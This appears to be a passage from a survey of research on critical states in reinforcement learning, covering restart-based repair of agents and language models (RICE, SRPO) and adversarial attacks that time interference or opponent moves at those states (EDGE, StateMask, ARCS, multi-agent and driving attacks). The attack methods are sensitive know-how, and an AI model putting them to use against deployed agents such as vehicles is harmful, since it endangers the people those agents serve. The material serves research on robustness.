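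The choice of states mattered much more in the other four tasks. In cyber defence, resetting to random states made the agent worse by 2.3 points, while resetting to critical states improved it by 3.6. In driving, the random version achieved only a fifth of RICE's gain and did worse than continued training. The mining result is also well outside the variation between runs. The malware result is less certain because its standard deviations are 7 to 9 percentage points.

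The repaired agents scored almost the same whether StateMask's mask network or RICE's simpler version supplied the critical states. In the MuJoCo tasks, resetting to the states that AIRS ranked highest gave results between those for random states and those for RICE.

The RICE paper also reports tests on three of the MuJoCo bodies with sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it has moved a certain distance. RICE learned faster than the other methods on these tasks, and in the sparse version of Walker2d, continued PPO training could not get the agent past the point where it had stalled. RICE also did best at repairing a Hopper agent that had been trained with soft actor-critic instead of PPO. Switching that agent to PPO helped too, so a stalled agent may sometimes need only a different training algorithm.

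### Overfitting to critical states

Training only from critical states made two agents worse. The cyber defence score fell from −23.64 to −26.98 and the driving score from 10.30 to 7.62, although the driving results vary enough between runs that some of that fall may be chance. RICE improved both agents using the same explanations, so poor explanations cannot be the reason for the lower scores.

The RICE team attribute the damage to overfitting, and examined it most closely in malware mutation. The table shows the agent's success rate over 500 runs after different kinds of training:

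| Training | Tested from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal starts | 33.8% |
| Continued PPO | Normal starts | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Normal starts | 36.2% |
| Mixed starts | Normal starts | 58.4% |
| Mixed starts and exploration bonus | Normal starts | 68.2% |

After training on critical states alone, the agent did well when tested from one of them but much worse from a normal start. This comparison would be stronger if the team had also tested the original agent from the critical states, since an episode that begins partway through may be easier. Adding normal starts to the training raised the success rate from 36.2% to 58.4%, a clearer result because both tests used normal starts. The exploration bonus then added another 10 percentage points.

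Overfitting happens partly because the agent has to reach the critical state before it can use what it learned there. The same network controls every step of the episode, so training from critical states can also change the agent's opening moves. If no training episode begins at the normal start, those moves can get worse without being corrected, and the new policy may then reach different states from the ones it practised.

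The team tried values of p from 0 to 1. Results were poor at both ends and generally best when 25% or 50% of episodes started from critical states. The size of the exploration bonus made little difference as long as there was one.

By studying the explanations, the team also found two flaws in the reward function for malware mutation. An agent trained with a corrected reward succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the original agent and 57.5% after RICE's repair. As with CyberBattleSim, the explanation was most useful when a person used it to find a mistake in the task itself.

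*RICE* also notes that a state can be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there, so practising it teaches the agent very little. Better mixing would not solve this problem. The paper suggests filtering out such states in future work, for example by checking whether the policy has stopped changing there.

### Choosing restarts by where games are lost

A developer can also use a large language model to choose restart states. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the model recorded episodes and has it identify the critical states and explain each choice. In Pong, the prompt specifies which position of the ball ends the episode and requests the states where an action is likely to lead to it. This avoids training a mask network, but someone must first describe failure in words.

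Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, used an even simpler guide to where to restart training. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions over three acts, each with monsters, elite enemies and a boss. In an early measurement, one agent made only 7% of its decisions against the final act's boss but had 59% of its losses there, so ordinary training gave it little practice where it failed most.

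Their method divides the game into twelve situations, such as the start of an act or the first decision of a boss fight, and counts where complete runs end in defeat. When the agent loses a fight, the method assigns 65% of the blame to that fight and 35% to the start of the act, because the agent may have built a poor deck since then. Half the training episodes begin at a normal start, and the other half begin from saved states, with more drawn from the situations that receive more blame. Within each situation, the method favours states from which the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

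Chen and Xie compared this with normal starts only and with restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations. They trained agents for two of the game's characters from three random initialisations each, with the same number of training decisions for all three methods. The table shows the wins in 1,024 new games:

| Character and initialisation | Normal starts only | Even restarts | Failure-driven restarts |
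|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |

For the Regent, even restarts and normal starts each produced 214 wins, while failure-driven restarts produced 324. For the Silent, the three totals were 171, 160 and 172, so the method made no clear difference. Chen and Xie could not establish why failure-driven restarts helped only the Regent, since the rule, network and budget were the same for both characters.

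They also show why the stage that causes the most losses may not be the best one to practise. Suppose that a player must pass two stages, with a 60% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of then passing the second, for an overall chance of 30%. The first stage ends 40% of runs and the second ends 30%. But raising the chance of passing the first stage by 10 points increases the overall chance to 35%, while raising the second by 10 points increases it to 36%, so the second stage is the better one to practise.

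Chen and Xie also tried a more concentrated version. At the highest difficulty, a run ends with two boss fights in a row, and they restarted training from the second. They repeated each practice fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. The Ironclad, a third character, won about as often as it did when an agent continued its usual training for the same number of updates, with 141 wins compared with 138. The Regent did worse, with 102 wins compared with 138. Because the practice differed in several ways, the experiment does not prove that overfitting caused the drop, but the result resembles the damage that *RICE* found when agents trained on critical states alone.

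### Language models that restart from their own mistakes

Researchers now use similar restarts to train language models with reinforcement learning. When a model solves a problem, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and each new reasoning step is an action. A reset needs no simulator, because the program can keep the first part of a solution and have the model write a new ending.

The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to each problem. It makes every part of an above-average solution more likely and every part of a below-average one less likely. A solution with nine good steps and one fatal error therefore counts as bad throughout. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, proposed a more selective method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO):

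1. The model writes solutions from the beginning until one is wrong.
2. The same model rereads the failed solution and names the first incorrect step.
3. The program keeps everything before that step, and the model writes four new endings.
4. Training compares the four endings with one another and changes only the probabilities of the newly written text.
5. Four ordinary solutions to the same problem also go into the update.

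The random control, RRPO, is identical except that it restarts from a randomly chosen step.

Samanta and colleagues also define more precisely which states are worth a restart. They call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least a threshold τ:

maxₐ A(s,a) ≥ τ

A state can be critical without being improvable. In the earlier Pong example, the arriving ball is critical because a wrong move is so damaging, but the best move has an advantage of only 0.16, so with τ = 0.2 the state is not improvable. Their theorem covers a single update, rather than a whole training run, for an idealised training method that can identify improvable states. If a fraction p of the visited states are improvable and the rest offer almost no gain, the method needs p² times as many samples for its guarantee as one that restarts at random. When one state in ten is improvable, it needs a hundredth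 of the samples, and the guaranteed gain per update is five times as large.

In practice, the model's own judgement has to replace that perfect knowledge. Samanta and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO scored highest on seven sets with the larger model and six with the smaller one, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO overall. On commonsense questions, for instance, the larger model scored 80.6% with SRPO, 77.7% with RRPO and 66.1% with GRPO.

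Some of these differences are uncertain. After RRPO training, the smaller model's score on the same commonsense questions had a standard deviation of 25.7 points over three runs, so SRPO's lead there may come from avoiding an occasional failed run. SRPO also did not improve the larger model on new olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on. The model scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after.

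The coding experiment gives clearer support. On 383 programming problems, SRPO achieved a higher pass rate than the other two methods and reached the same pass rates two to three times faster. RRPO was no faster than GRPO, so restarts helped only when the model chose where to restart. Training and testing used the same problems with different checks, so the experiment does not measure how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

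Samanta and colleagues then compared the model's choice of step with that of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half the time, the smaller model restarted at or before the first error. At least one of the four new endings was correct in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% of the cases where it restarted too late and kept the error.

They also tried using all eight attempts for restarts. On most of the question sets, an even split between ordinary solutions and restarts worked better. This agrees with RICE's best range of 25% to 50%, although the agents and tasks have little in common.

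The SRPO paper left agents that act over many steps, such as by browsing or running programs, to future work. Other researchers have started on them. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for steps in a failed run where a different action leads to success, then trains the model to prefer that action to the original. This check addresses a weakness of masking, which shows that an action matters but not that a better one exists. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) concentrates many new attempts on error-prone points in failed solutions, while still training on complete solutions.

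*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent called ROME, restarts training from points in successful runs instead. The agent first practises the end of an expert's run, where few steps remain, and then moves back to earlier decisions that proved crucial. This makes very hard tasks learnable, but it requires an expert run.

Restarting can also rescue a single failed task without any training. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does this for systems of several language-model agents. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of candidates with a chosen probability of containing the right one. In this case, the candidates are consecutive steps that probably include the decisive error. The system returns to the first of these steps and tries again with information about the failed attempt. The models may make the same mistake in the next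 task because their weights don't change.

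## 2020 to 2026: attacks that do not control the victim's actions

The EDGE and StateMask attacks force the victim to make random moves at its critical steps, so the attacker must control the victim's actions. Several groups have tried to cause the same harm with less access. Some attack through the moves of another player, and others find the critical states from video that does not record the agent's actions. Most of these methods still override the victim's actions at some stage, even if only while preparing the attack.

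### Winning through an opponent's legal moves

In many settings, an attacker cannot directly change the victim's inputs or outputs but can act in the same environment, as another driver or trader would. Gleave and colleagues showed that such an attacker can still succeed. Their victims were simulated robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker controlled the opponent and could play any number of games against the victim, but could not access the victim's weights.

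Because the victim's policy no longer changed, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker trained an opponent with PPO for 20 million steps, rewarding it only at the end of each game. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, this produced the collapsing blocker from EDGE's defence experiment, which won 86% of its games. In Sumo-Human, a wrestling game where a player who falls loses, the opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, opponents trained this way won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

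This attack does not identify critical states. The opponent learns only whether it won, and has to discover through practice when its moves matter.

### ARCS trains the opponent around critical states

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presented ARCS, which gives the opponent more guidance by combining rewards written by a language model with extra training around the victim's critical states. The opponent sees the victim's observations as well as its own, but during the game it can influence the victim only through its own moves.

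The language model GPT-4o first writes the rewards:

1. A prompt describes the game and the available measurements, and GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions as computer code.
2. An opponent trains briefly with each candidate, and the program records its win rate and the size of each part of the reward.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, picks the best candidate. That function and its results go into the next prompt.

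After four rounds, the final opponent is trained with the best reward function. For Sumo-Human, this function combines a score for standing steadily with a score for combat, which includes approaching the victim and unbalancing it. The weight on combat is 0.3 plus 0.7 times the opponent's win rate, so an opponent that rarely wins earns most of its reward by staying upright, and combat counts for more as it wins more often.

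Jiang and colleagues describe the rewards as tailored to the victim's weaknesses, but the tailoring comes mainly from choosing the candidate reward function that works best against that victim. Their example prompt allows the reward code to query the victim's policy and test how it reacts to altered observations, but none of the three reward functions they print, all for robot games, does this. These functions mostly reward sensible play, such as a blocker staying upright in front of the runner.

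The second part of ARCS is a selector that finds the victim's critical states. StateMask looks for states where random actions leave the return unchanged. The ARCS selector looks for a limited number of states where they lower it most:

minimise η subject to 20 ≤ N ≤ 40

Here η is the victim's expected return when random actions replace its own in N states. The lower limit stops the selector from choosing almost nothing, and the upper limit stops it from randomising the whole game. Penalties enforce both limits during training. The penalty for choosing too many states is:

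([max(ν + 5(N − 40), 0)]² − ν²) / 10

The multiplier ν rises while N is above the limit. If ν is 0, choosing 45 states costs 62.5 and choosing 40 costs nothing.

Training the selector requires forcing random actions on the victim, which the stated rules of the attack forbid. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the victim in a simulator and control over that copy's actions. This is still an advance, because the attacker no longer needs that control during the real game, but it requires more access than Gleave and colleagues assumed. Their attacker only had to play against the victim.

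In the last stage, the opponent trains further with a bonus at critical states:

R_total = R + 0.3 · (ΔA − ΔO) · c

R is the reward written by GPT-4o, and c is 1 if the victim's next state is critical and 0 otherwise. ΔO is the distance between the victim's actual next observation and a learned model's prediction of it. ΔA is the distance between the victim's actual action and a second model's prediction of it. Jiang and colleagues intend the bonus to reward small changes in what the victim sees that cause large changes in what it does.

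As written, however, both distances are prediction errors, because the first model already accounts for the opponent's own move. The opponent earns the bonus when the victim does something unexpected in a predictable situation, which could be a mistake or a good move that the model failed to predict.

### What the critical states added

Jiang and colleagues tested ARCS in three robot games and three driving tasks, in which the attacker controls another car. They also added the critical-state training to two older methods. One is the win-or-lose reward that Gleave and colleagues used. The other, from 2021, rewards the opponent both for its own success and for reducing the victim's reward. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent, before and after critical-state training:

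| Environment | Win-or-lose reward | 2021 method | GPT-4o's reward (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 37 → 43 | 51 → 59 | 60 → 65 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 51 → 57 | 74 → 79 | 80 → 85 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 68 → 75 | 80 → 86 | 87 → 91 |
| Merging onto a highway | 33 → 37 | 38 → 44 | 53 → 60 |
| Leaving a highway | 28 → 33 | 41 → 45 | 51 → 55 |
| Car cutting in from a ramp | 27 → 31 | 33 → 38 | 51 → 54 |

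Critical-state training added 3 to 8 percentage points in every case. The written rewards usually added more. Before any critical-state training, they outperformed the win-or-lose reward by 19 to 29 points and the 2021 method by 6 to 18 points.

Even the 3 to 8 points may not all be due to the critical states, because the opponents also received more training. Jiang and colleagues did not test the same amount of training without the bonus, or with a bonus at random states. In RICE's MuJoCo repairs, a similar random control achieved most of the gain.

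The win-or-lose opponent also looks weak. It won 51% of its games in You-Shall-Not-Pass, whereas the best of five opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained in this way won 86%. The complete ARCS method won 85%. The victims or training settings may have differed, but comparing ARCS with the weaker opponent probably exaggerates its advantage over the original method.

A separate experiment did include a random control for the selector. It forced the victim to take random actions either at the selected states or at the same number of randomly chosen ones. The table shows how often the victim failed, in per cent:

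| Environment | No interference | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 65 | 68 | 88 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52 | 57 | 79 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 48 | 51 | 83 |
| Merging onto a highway | 43 | 47 | 72 |
| Leaving a highway | 39 | 45 | 70 |
| Car cutting in from a ramp | 41 | 46 | 68 |

Attacking at random times raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 points, while attacking at the times the selector chose raised it by 23 to 35. This is strong evidence that the selector finds states that matter. It also confirms, with a proper random control, that timing matters against the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

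But this test again controls the victim's actions. When the ARCS opponent had to exploit the critical states through its own moves, using those states added only 3 to 7 points. The two experiments have different starting points, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a large difference is plausible. An opponent can only make a mistake more likely at a critical moment, not force one, and an opponent trained to win may already have learned to exploit many of those moments.

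### Finding critical states in video

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep State Identifier, which needs only the video frames and the return of each episode to find critical states. Unlike EDGE, it does not need a record of the agent's actions.

It trains two networks together. The return predictor reads an episode and predicts its return. The detector gives each frame a weight m between 0 and 1, which serves as its importance score. Multiplying a frame by a weight near 0 almost erases it. The detector's training minimises:

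E(m · s) + 0.005 · Σm − 2 · E((1 − m) · s)

Here s is the sequence of frames and E is the predictor's error. The first term requires the highlighted frames to be enough to predict the return. The second favours highlighting few frames, since otherwise the detector could keep them all. The third favours making the remaining frames useless for prediction, so that the detector does not leave out important ones. In one test, the predictor was right 98.7% of the time with all frames, 98.4% with the highlighted ones and 55.6% with the rest.

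Liu and colleagues also tested the detector in a maze where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The detector's average weight was 0.67 when the agent opened an ordinary door without the key, 0.81 when it opened one with the key, and 0.88 when it opened the locked door. The detector had evidently learned that opening a door matters more once the agent has the key.

Like EDGE, the method may highlight moments that reveal the result but come too late to change it. To check that the highlighted states matter, Liu and colleagues repeated EDGE's attack, forcing random actions at the 30 highest-ranked of 200 steps. The method finds critical states from video instead of a record of actions, but the attacker must still control the victim's actions to carry out the attack.

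The Pong agent's win rate fell by 77.7 percentage points, compared with 65.5 for EDGE. A detector trained on videos of ten different agents increased the fall to 85.9 points. In the two robot games, with numerical states instead of video, win rates fell by 45.1 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 48.0 in Kick-And-Defend, compared with 35.1 and 43.5 for EDGE.

Liu and colleagues also included the random control that the EDGE paper lacked. Random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps cut the Pong agent's win rate by about 55 points. If the two set-ups are comparable, attacking EDGE's 30 steps cut the win rate by only about 11 points more than attacking random steps, and the four methods that EDGE beat did worse than random selection. EDGE's attack on only ten steps is more impressive, because it did nearly as much damage with a third as many steps.

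The detector can also help with training. In the Atari game Seaquest, Liu and colleagues used it to decide how many future rewards a DQN agent should count before relying on its own estimate of the rest. Each update counted rewards up to the most critical state within the next five steps. This agent reached a return of 4,147, compared with 1,987 when the count always covered five steps. Choosing the number of steps at random gave 3,250, more than half of the improvement. The detector had also learned from 8,000 recordings of trained agents, which the comparison agents did not have.

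### Critical states do not always transfer

An attacker may be able to study one version of an agent but have to attack another. Liu and colleagues tested this by using their detector against Pong agents that it had never seen. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, after random actions at 30 steps:

| Victim | Random steps | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
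|---|---|---|---|
| Agent seen in training | −54.9 | −77.7 | −85.9 |
| New random initialisation | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Different length of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
| Different network size | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

The detector trained on one agent did worse than random timing against every unfamiliar agent, even those that differed only in their amount of training. Retraining an agent might therefore make an attacker's old list of critical states less effective than random timing.

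Training the detector on recordings from several agents solved the problem in Pong. Liu and colleagues suggest that this works because each agent visits its own range of states, so the detector learns more about the game and less about one agent's habits. The method requires access to a varied set of agents for the same task. All the victims played the same simple game, so the result does not show that a detector would transfer as well in a task where agents can succeed in very different ways.

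Attacks that alter an agent's observations can transfer too. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes experiments in which attacks designed for a DQN agent still worked against agents trained with other algorithms. Attacks designed for an agent trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, also transferred but had to be applied more often.

### Timed attacks on teams and vehicles

Many attacks from 2025 and 2026 target teams of agents, where the attacker can choose whom to attack as well as when. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that disrupts one team member and then the members that respond to help it. The attacker chooses when to attack using a model that predicts future states and estimates how much each possible attack would reduce the team's Q value. This requires the team's value function, data from the team's play, and control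 over several agents' actions.

In six StarCraft II scenarios, the attack cut the team's average win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%, while a random attack cut it to 78.6%. In the 8m scenario, a single four-step attack cut the win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. The random attack chose its targets and actions at random as well as its timing, so timing explains only part of the difference. In two scenarios, randomising only the timing made the attack less damaging.

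Not all recent attacks select when to act. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) alters both the observations and the actions of randomly selected team members at every step. The attack requires the weights of the agents' policies and of the critic, the network that estimates Q values during training. The largest reported loss of reward was 9.9%, in a task where three agents chase one target. Random noise in the same observations and actions caused a loss of 9.0%, so the calculated changes did little more damage than random ones.

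*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an observation attack that also requires the policies and critic. One version aims to raise a separate safety cost instead of lowering the reward. Such an attack could make a team more dangerous with little effect on its return, so measuring the return alone might not reveal it.

Other methods learn whom or when to attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) trains a policy to choose one team member and a harmful action at each step, without access to the victims' weights. In *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), the attacker alters a driving agent's observations and decides at each step whether to use part of a fixed attack budget. Advice from an expert policy makes this decision easier to learn. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline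 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker alters the recordings from which an agent learns, spreading one budget across the whole dataset. The paper cites a 2024 attack that targets critical time steps in such data.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studied attacks on the messages that agents send one another. The attacker has full access to the networks and alters some of the messages that one agent receives. For each message, the attacker adds up the absolute gradients, which measure how strongly small changes in the message could push the agent towards a harmful action. The attacker strikes when the total for the most sensitive messages exceeds a threshold.

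The results from a traffic simulation with up to 20 vehicles show why timing matters even when every attempt changes the victim's action. In this version, the vehicles share everything they observe, and each attack affects about a quarter of the time steps:

| Timing rule | Attacks that changed the action | Collisions per episode | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest Q | 100% | 0.17 | −29.1 |
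| Highest minus lowest Q | 96% | 8.08 | −110.5 |
| Gradient size, aiming for worse actions | 99% | 13.55 | −169.8 |

The rule based on the ratio of Q values changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions. The rule in the third row, which compares the best and worst actions as the 2017 strategically timed attack did, caused far more harm with a similar number of attacks.

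The gradient rule's lead depends on which action the attacker tries to induce. When the attack aimed for any change of action rather than a worse action, the gradient rule lowered the reward only to −31.1, while the older rule lowered it to −110.5. The gradient rule probably did worse here because an agent's action is easiest to change when the agent has little preference between its options, which is often when the choice matters least.

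The gradient-based attacks were also much less effective against agents that had learned to send short, two-number messages. Standen and colleagues found that their methods improved the attack in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack frequency. In a navigation task, five of the eight attacks they compared helped the victims when used at a quarter of the steps, raising the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. The agents' usual actions were evidently not the best available, so some of the forced changes corrected their mistakes.

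## Why the same states yield large losses and small gains

The StateMask experiments used one explanation method both to attack a Pong agent and to repair it. Making random moves at the 10% of steps the method ranked highest lowered the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points, while retraining the agent from the method's top-ranked stretches raised it by 1.87. Part of the difference arises because the agent's win rate started at 91%, so it could fall by 91 percentage points but rise by only 9. But the attack caused about 94% of the possible loss, while retraining achieved only about 20% of the possible gain.

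### Splitting the gap in two

The lazy gap, the difference between the best and the average Q value in a state, measures how much the choice of action matters there. It takes no account of which action the agent already chooses. If the agent chooses action a, we can split the gap into two parts:

max Q − average Q = (max Q − Q(s,a)) + (Q(s,a) − average Q)

The first part is the most a developer can gain by correcting this one action. The second is the average loss when an attacker replaces the action with a random one. This split explains much of what the papers on attack and repair found, although they don't use it to compare the two.

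Suppose a state offers four actions with Q values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the gap is 0.5 whichever action the agent prefers. What an attacker or a developer can do with the state depends on that preference:

| Q value of the agent's action | Gain from the best action | Average loss from a random action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

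Most of a well-trained agent's critical states fall in the first row, where changing its action can cause a large loss but only a small gain. In the last row, a random move helps the agent on average.

For an agent that varies its moves, V(s) replaces Q(s,a). In the earlier Pong example, a perfect correction as the ball arrives adds 0.16, but a random move subtracts about 0.91.

In *UTILITY*, Liu and Zhu (2025) use the first part of the split, which they call an action's "misleading level", to decide what to repair. Their method needs only recordings of the agent and an environment to practise in. It learns a policy that imitates the agent, estimates that policy's Q values, and lists the recorded actions with the highest misleading levels. Retraining then limits how often the agent may repeat those actions and adjusts the reward. Liu and Zhu report better results than earlier methods on MuJoCo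 tasks.

They also prove that a policy is optimal if every action it takes has a misleading level of zero. A suboptimal policy therefore takes at least one action that could be corrected, but that action may be in a state that an explanation method ranks low. StateMask looks for states where a random action changes the return, which is the second part of the split. In the table's three cases, a random action changes the expected return by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, so StateMask would probably rank the second case last, even though a correction there would raise the expected return by 0.4.

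The filter that *RICE* proposes would remove critical states where the agent already acts well, like the one in the first row. It would not find mistakes that the ranking had missed.

### What the split leaves out

The calculation assumes that one action changes and the agent then plays as before. Real attacks change many actions, and their combined effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects, as the robot games showed. Retraining can also change what the agent does later in the episode, so the gain from a repair can exceed the estimate from the first part of the split.

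The Q values also have to be accurate. An agent's own estimates may be poor in the states where it makes mistakes, because it has seldom tried the better action there.

Even with perfect Q values, the loss is easier to obtain than the gain. An attacker who controls the agent's actions gets the average loss immediately, without knowing which actions are bad. A developer has to find the best action and teach it to the network without making the agent worse in other states. The attacker's advantage shrinks when they can't override the victim's actions. In the ARCS experiments, training an opponent around the victim's critical states raised the opponent's success rate by only 3 to 8 points.

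### Weaker agents gain more

If well-trained agents gain little because they already act well at their critical states, weaker agents should gain more. Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask's patch on four of them. In Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough, they used agents from halfway through training. In Kick-And-Defend, they took the weakest of three ready-made kickers. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with the stronger agents' gains from StateMask's patch in the last column:

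| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask | StateMask, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +5.8 | +5.4 | +12.0 | +13.6 | +1.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +7.4 | +8.4 | +4.8 | +10.3 | +1.4 |
| Connect 4 | +24.8 | +35.8 | +36.2 | +37.6 | +2.4 |
| Breakthrough | +68.4 | +65.8 | +68.8 | +69.0 | Not tested |

The weaker agents gained 7 to 16 times as much as the stronger ones in the three games that allow a comparison. Individual matches show why. In Tic-Tac-Toe, StateMask highlighted only the well-trained agent's last move, which completed a winning line. Replacing that move with a random one could lose the game, but no other move would have been better. In a match that the half-trained Connect 4 agent lost, StateMask highlighted the second-to-last move. The agent had dropped its token into the seventh column, after which it could no longer win. It could still have won if it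 had chosen the second column.

These results fit the split, but they don't show that the critical states caused the improvement. A half-trained agent is likely to improve with almost any further training, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare the patch with ordinary training or with restarts from random states. In Breakthrough, the four explanations gave gains of 65.8 to 69.0 points, each with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the choice of explanation hardly mattered. It mattered more in Kick-And-Defend, where StateMask's patch gained twice as much as the lazy gap's.

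The size of the Breakthrough gain is uncertain. Before the patch, the agent's average return was −0.39, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so it won about 30% of its games. A gain of 69 points would raise that to 99%, about the level of the fully trained agent. But a win rate so close to 100% cannot have a standard deviation of 3 points. The table also labels the figures as improvements in win rate, while its caption labels them as reward increases. If they are reward increases, the win rate rose by about 35 points, still far more than any well-trained agent gained.

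The split also implies that weaker agents should lose less when attacked. Cheng and colleagues did not attack their weaker agents, so that half of the prediction is untested.

Another difficulty for repair is that StateMask and RICE rely on a sufficiently developed policy, according to *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which proposes tracing an agent's behaviour to its training data instead. StateMask still had the best fidelity scores on the four weaker agents, so this reliance may matter mainly for agents at an earlier stage of training, which also have the most to gain from repair.

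### Choosing states that training can improve

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that use software tools over several turns of a conversation. Its definition of a critical turn requires headroom, meaning that some action is better than the model's average choice, as in the improvable states in the SRPO experiments. The actions the model actually tries must also differ in value, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from.

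The second condition matters even when there is plenty of headroom. Suppose an agent always chooses the action worth 0.5 in the earlier example. It could gain 0.4, but it never tries the action worth 0.9, so ordinary training gives it no reason to switch. Chen and colleagues show that for a small update, the largest possible gain is approximately:

√(2εV)

Here ε limits how much the update can change the action probabilities, and V is the variance of the Q values across the actions the model tries. The gain is zero when V is zero.

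Measuring V takes care because the same action can succeed or fail depending on what happens later. Chen and colleagues stop the conversation at a chosen turn, sample several actions, and play out each one several times. Repeats of the same action differ only because of noise, so they compare the actions' averages to see whether the choice matters.

They tested the method on two kinds of problem, using a version of Gemma 4. In the first, a tool the model needs becomes available one turn after the user's request. In the second, the user leaves out a necessary detail and supplies it a turn later. For each, they trained the model either on the turn before the tool or detail arrived or on the turn after.

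| Problem | Turn trained | V | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | After (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool | Before | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing detail | Before (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing detail | After | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The method chose the better turn both times, while a rule that always picked the earlier turn, or always the later one, would have chosen the worse turn once. The gain of 14.3 points is the best-supported result because it is an average over four training runs. The other turns had one run each, tested on 200 problems, so the fall of 4.5 points is a difference of nine problems and may be partly chance.

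V was much better at predicting which turn to train than how much the model would gain. In the missing-tool problem, the formula gave the better turn about 1.6 times the potential gain of the other, but training on the better turn improved the model while training on the other made it worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the choice of turn and not the size of the predicted gain.

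### How strong the evidence is

A clean comparison of attack and repair would use the same agent for both and include a random control for each. None of the main studies does this:

| Method | Attack compared with random states? | Repair compared with random states? |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | No | No |
| StateMask | No | No |
| AIRS | No attack | No |
| Deep State Identifier | Yes | No patch |
| RICE | No attack | Yes |
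| EMAI | No | No |
| MAGIC-MASK | No | No patch |
| ARCS | Only with forced moves | No repair |
| SRPO | No attack | Yes |
| Critical-State RL | No attack | Only with one other turn |

AIRS and EMAI include random controls in their fidelity tests, but those tests don't measure how much the explanations add to a repair. Random controls for attacks and repairs sometimes weaken the case for targeting critical states and sometimes strengthen it. Random timing did much of the damage in Liu and colleagues' Pong attack but very little in the ARCS tests. RICE's random restarts achieved most of the gain in some tasks but did harm in another.

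The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Xian Wu and Xinyu Xing are authors of EDGE, StateMask and RICE, and two other StateMask authors, Jiahao Yu and Wenbo Guo, led the work on AIRS. The survey by Cheng and colleagues, which calls state-level explanations particularly valuable for debugging and improving agents, comes from the same group. The same people designed several of the methods, the fidelity test and the comparisons between the methods, though this does not make the results wrong.

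Maliha and Hougen, who developed MAGIC-MASK, work elsewhere, so their comparison of it with StateMask and EDGE could have provided an outside check. But their figures have another problem besides the doubtful Connect 4 rewards. For each of the four older methods, their measure of how much the policy changes has the same value, to two decimal places, in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and the driving simulator.

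The agents attacked in the StateMask experiments were mostly competent, but the paper's supplement doesn't mention training any of them to withstand interference. The attack results may therefore not hold for agents trained to recover from bad moves. Cheng and colleagues trained the Pong agent themselves, as well as the board-game agents, for which they used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They downloaded the robot and DouDizhu agents from public collections. For StarCraft II, the supplement lists only a built-in bot from a research toolkit.

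### Independent tests of explanations

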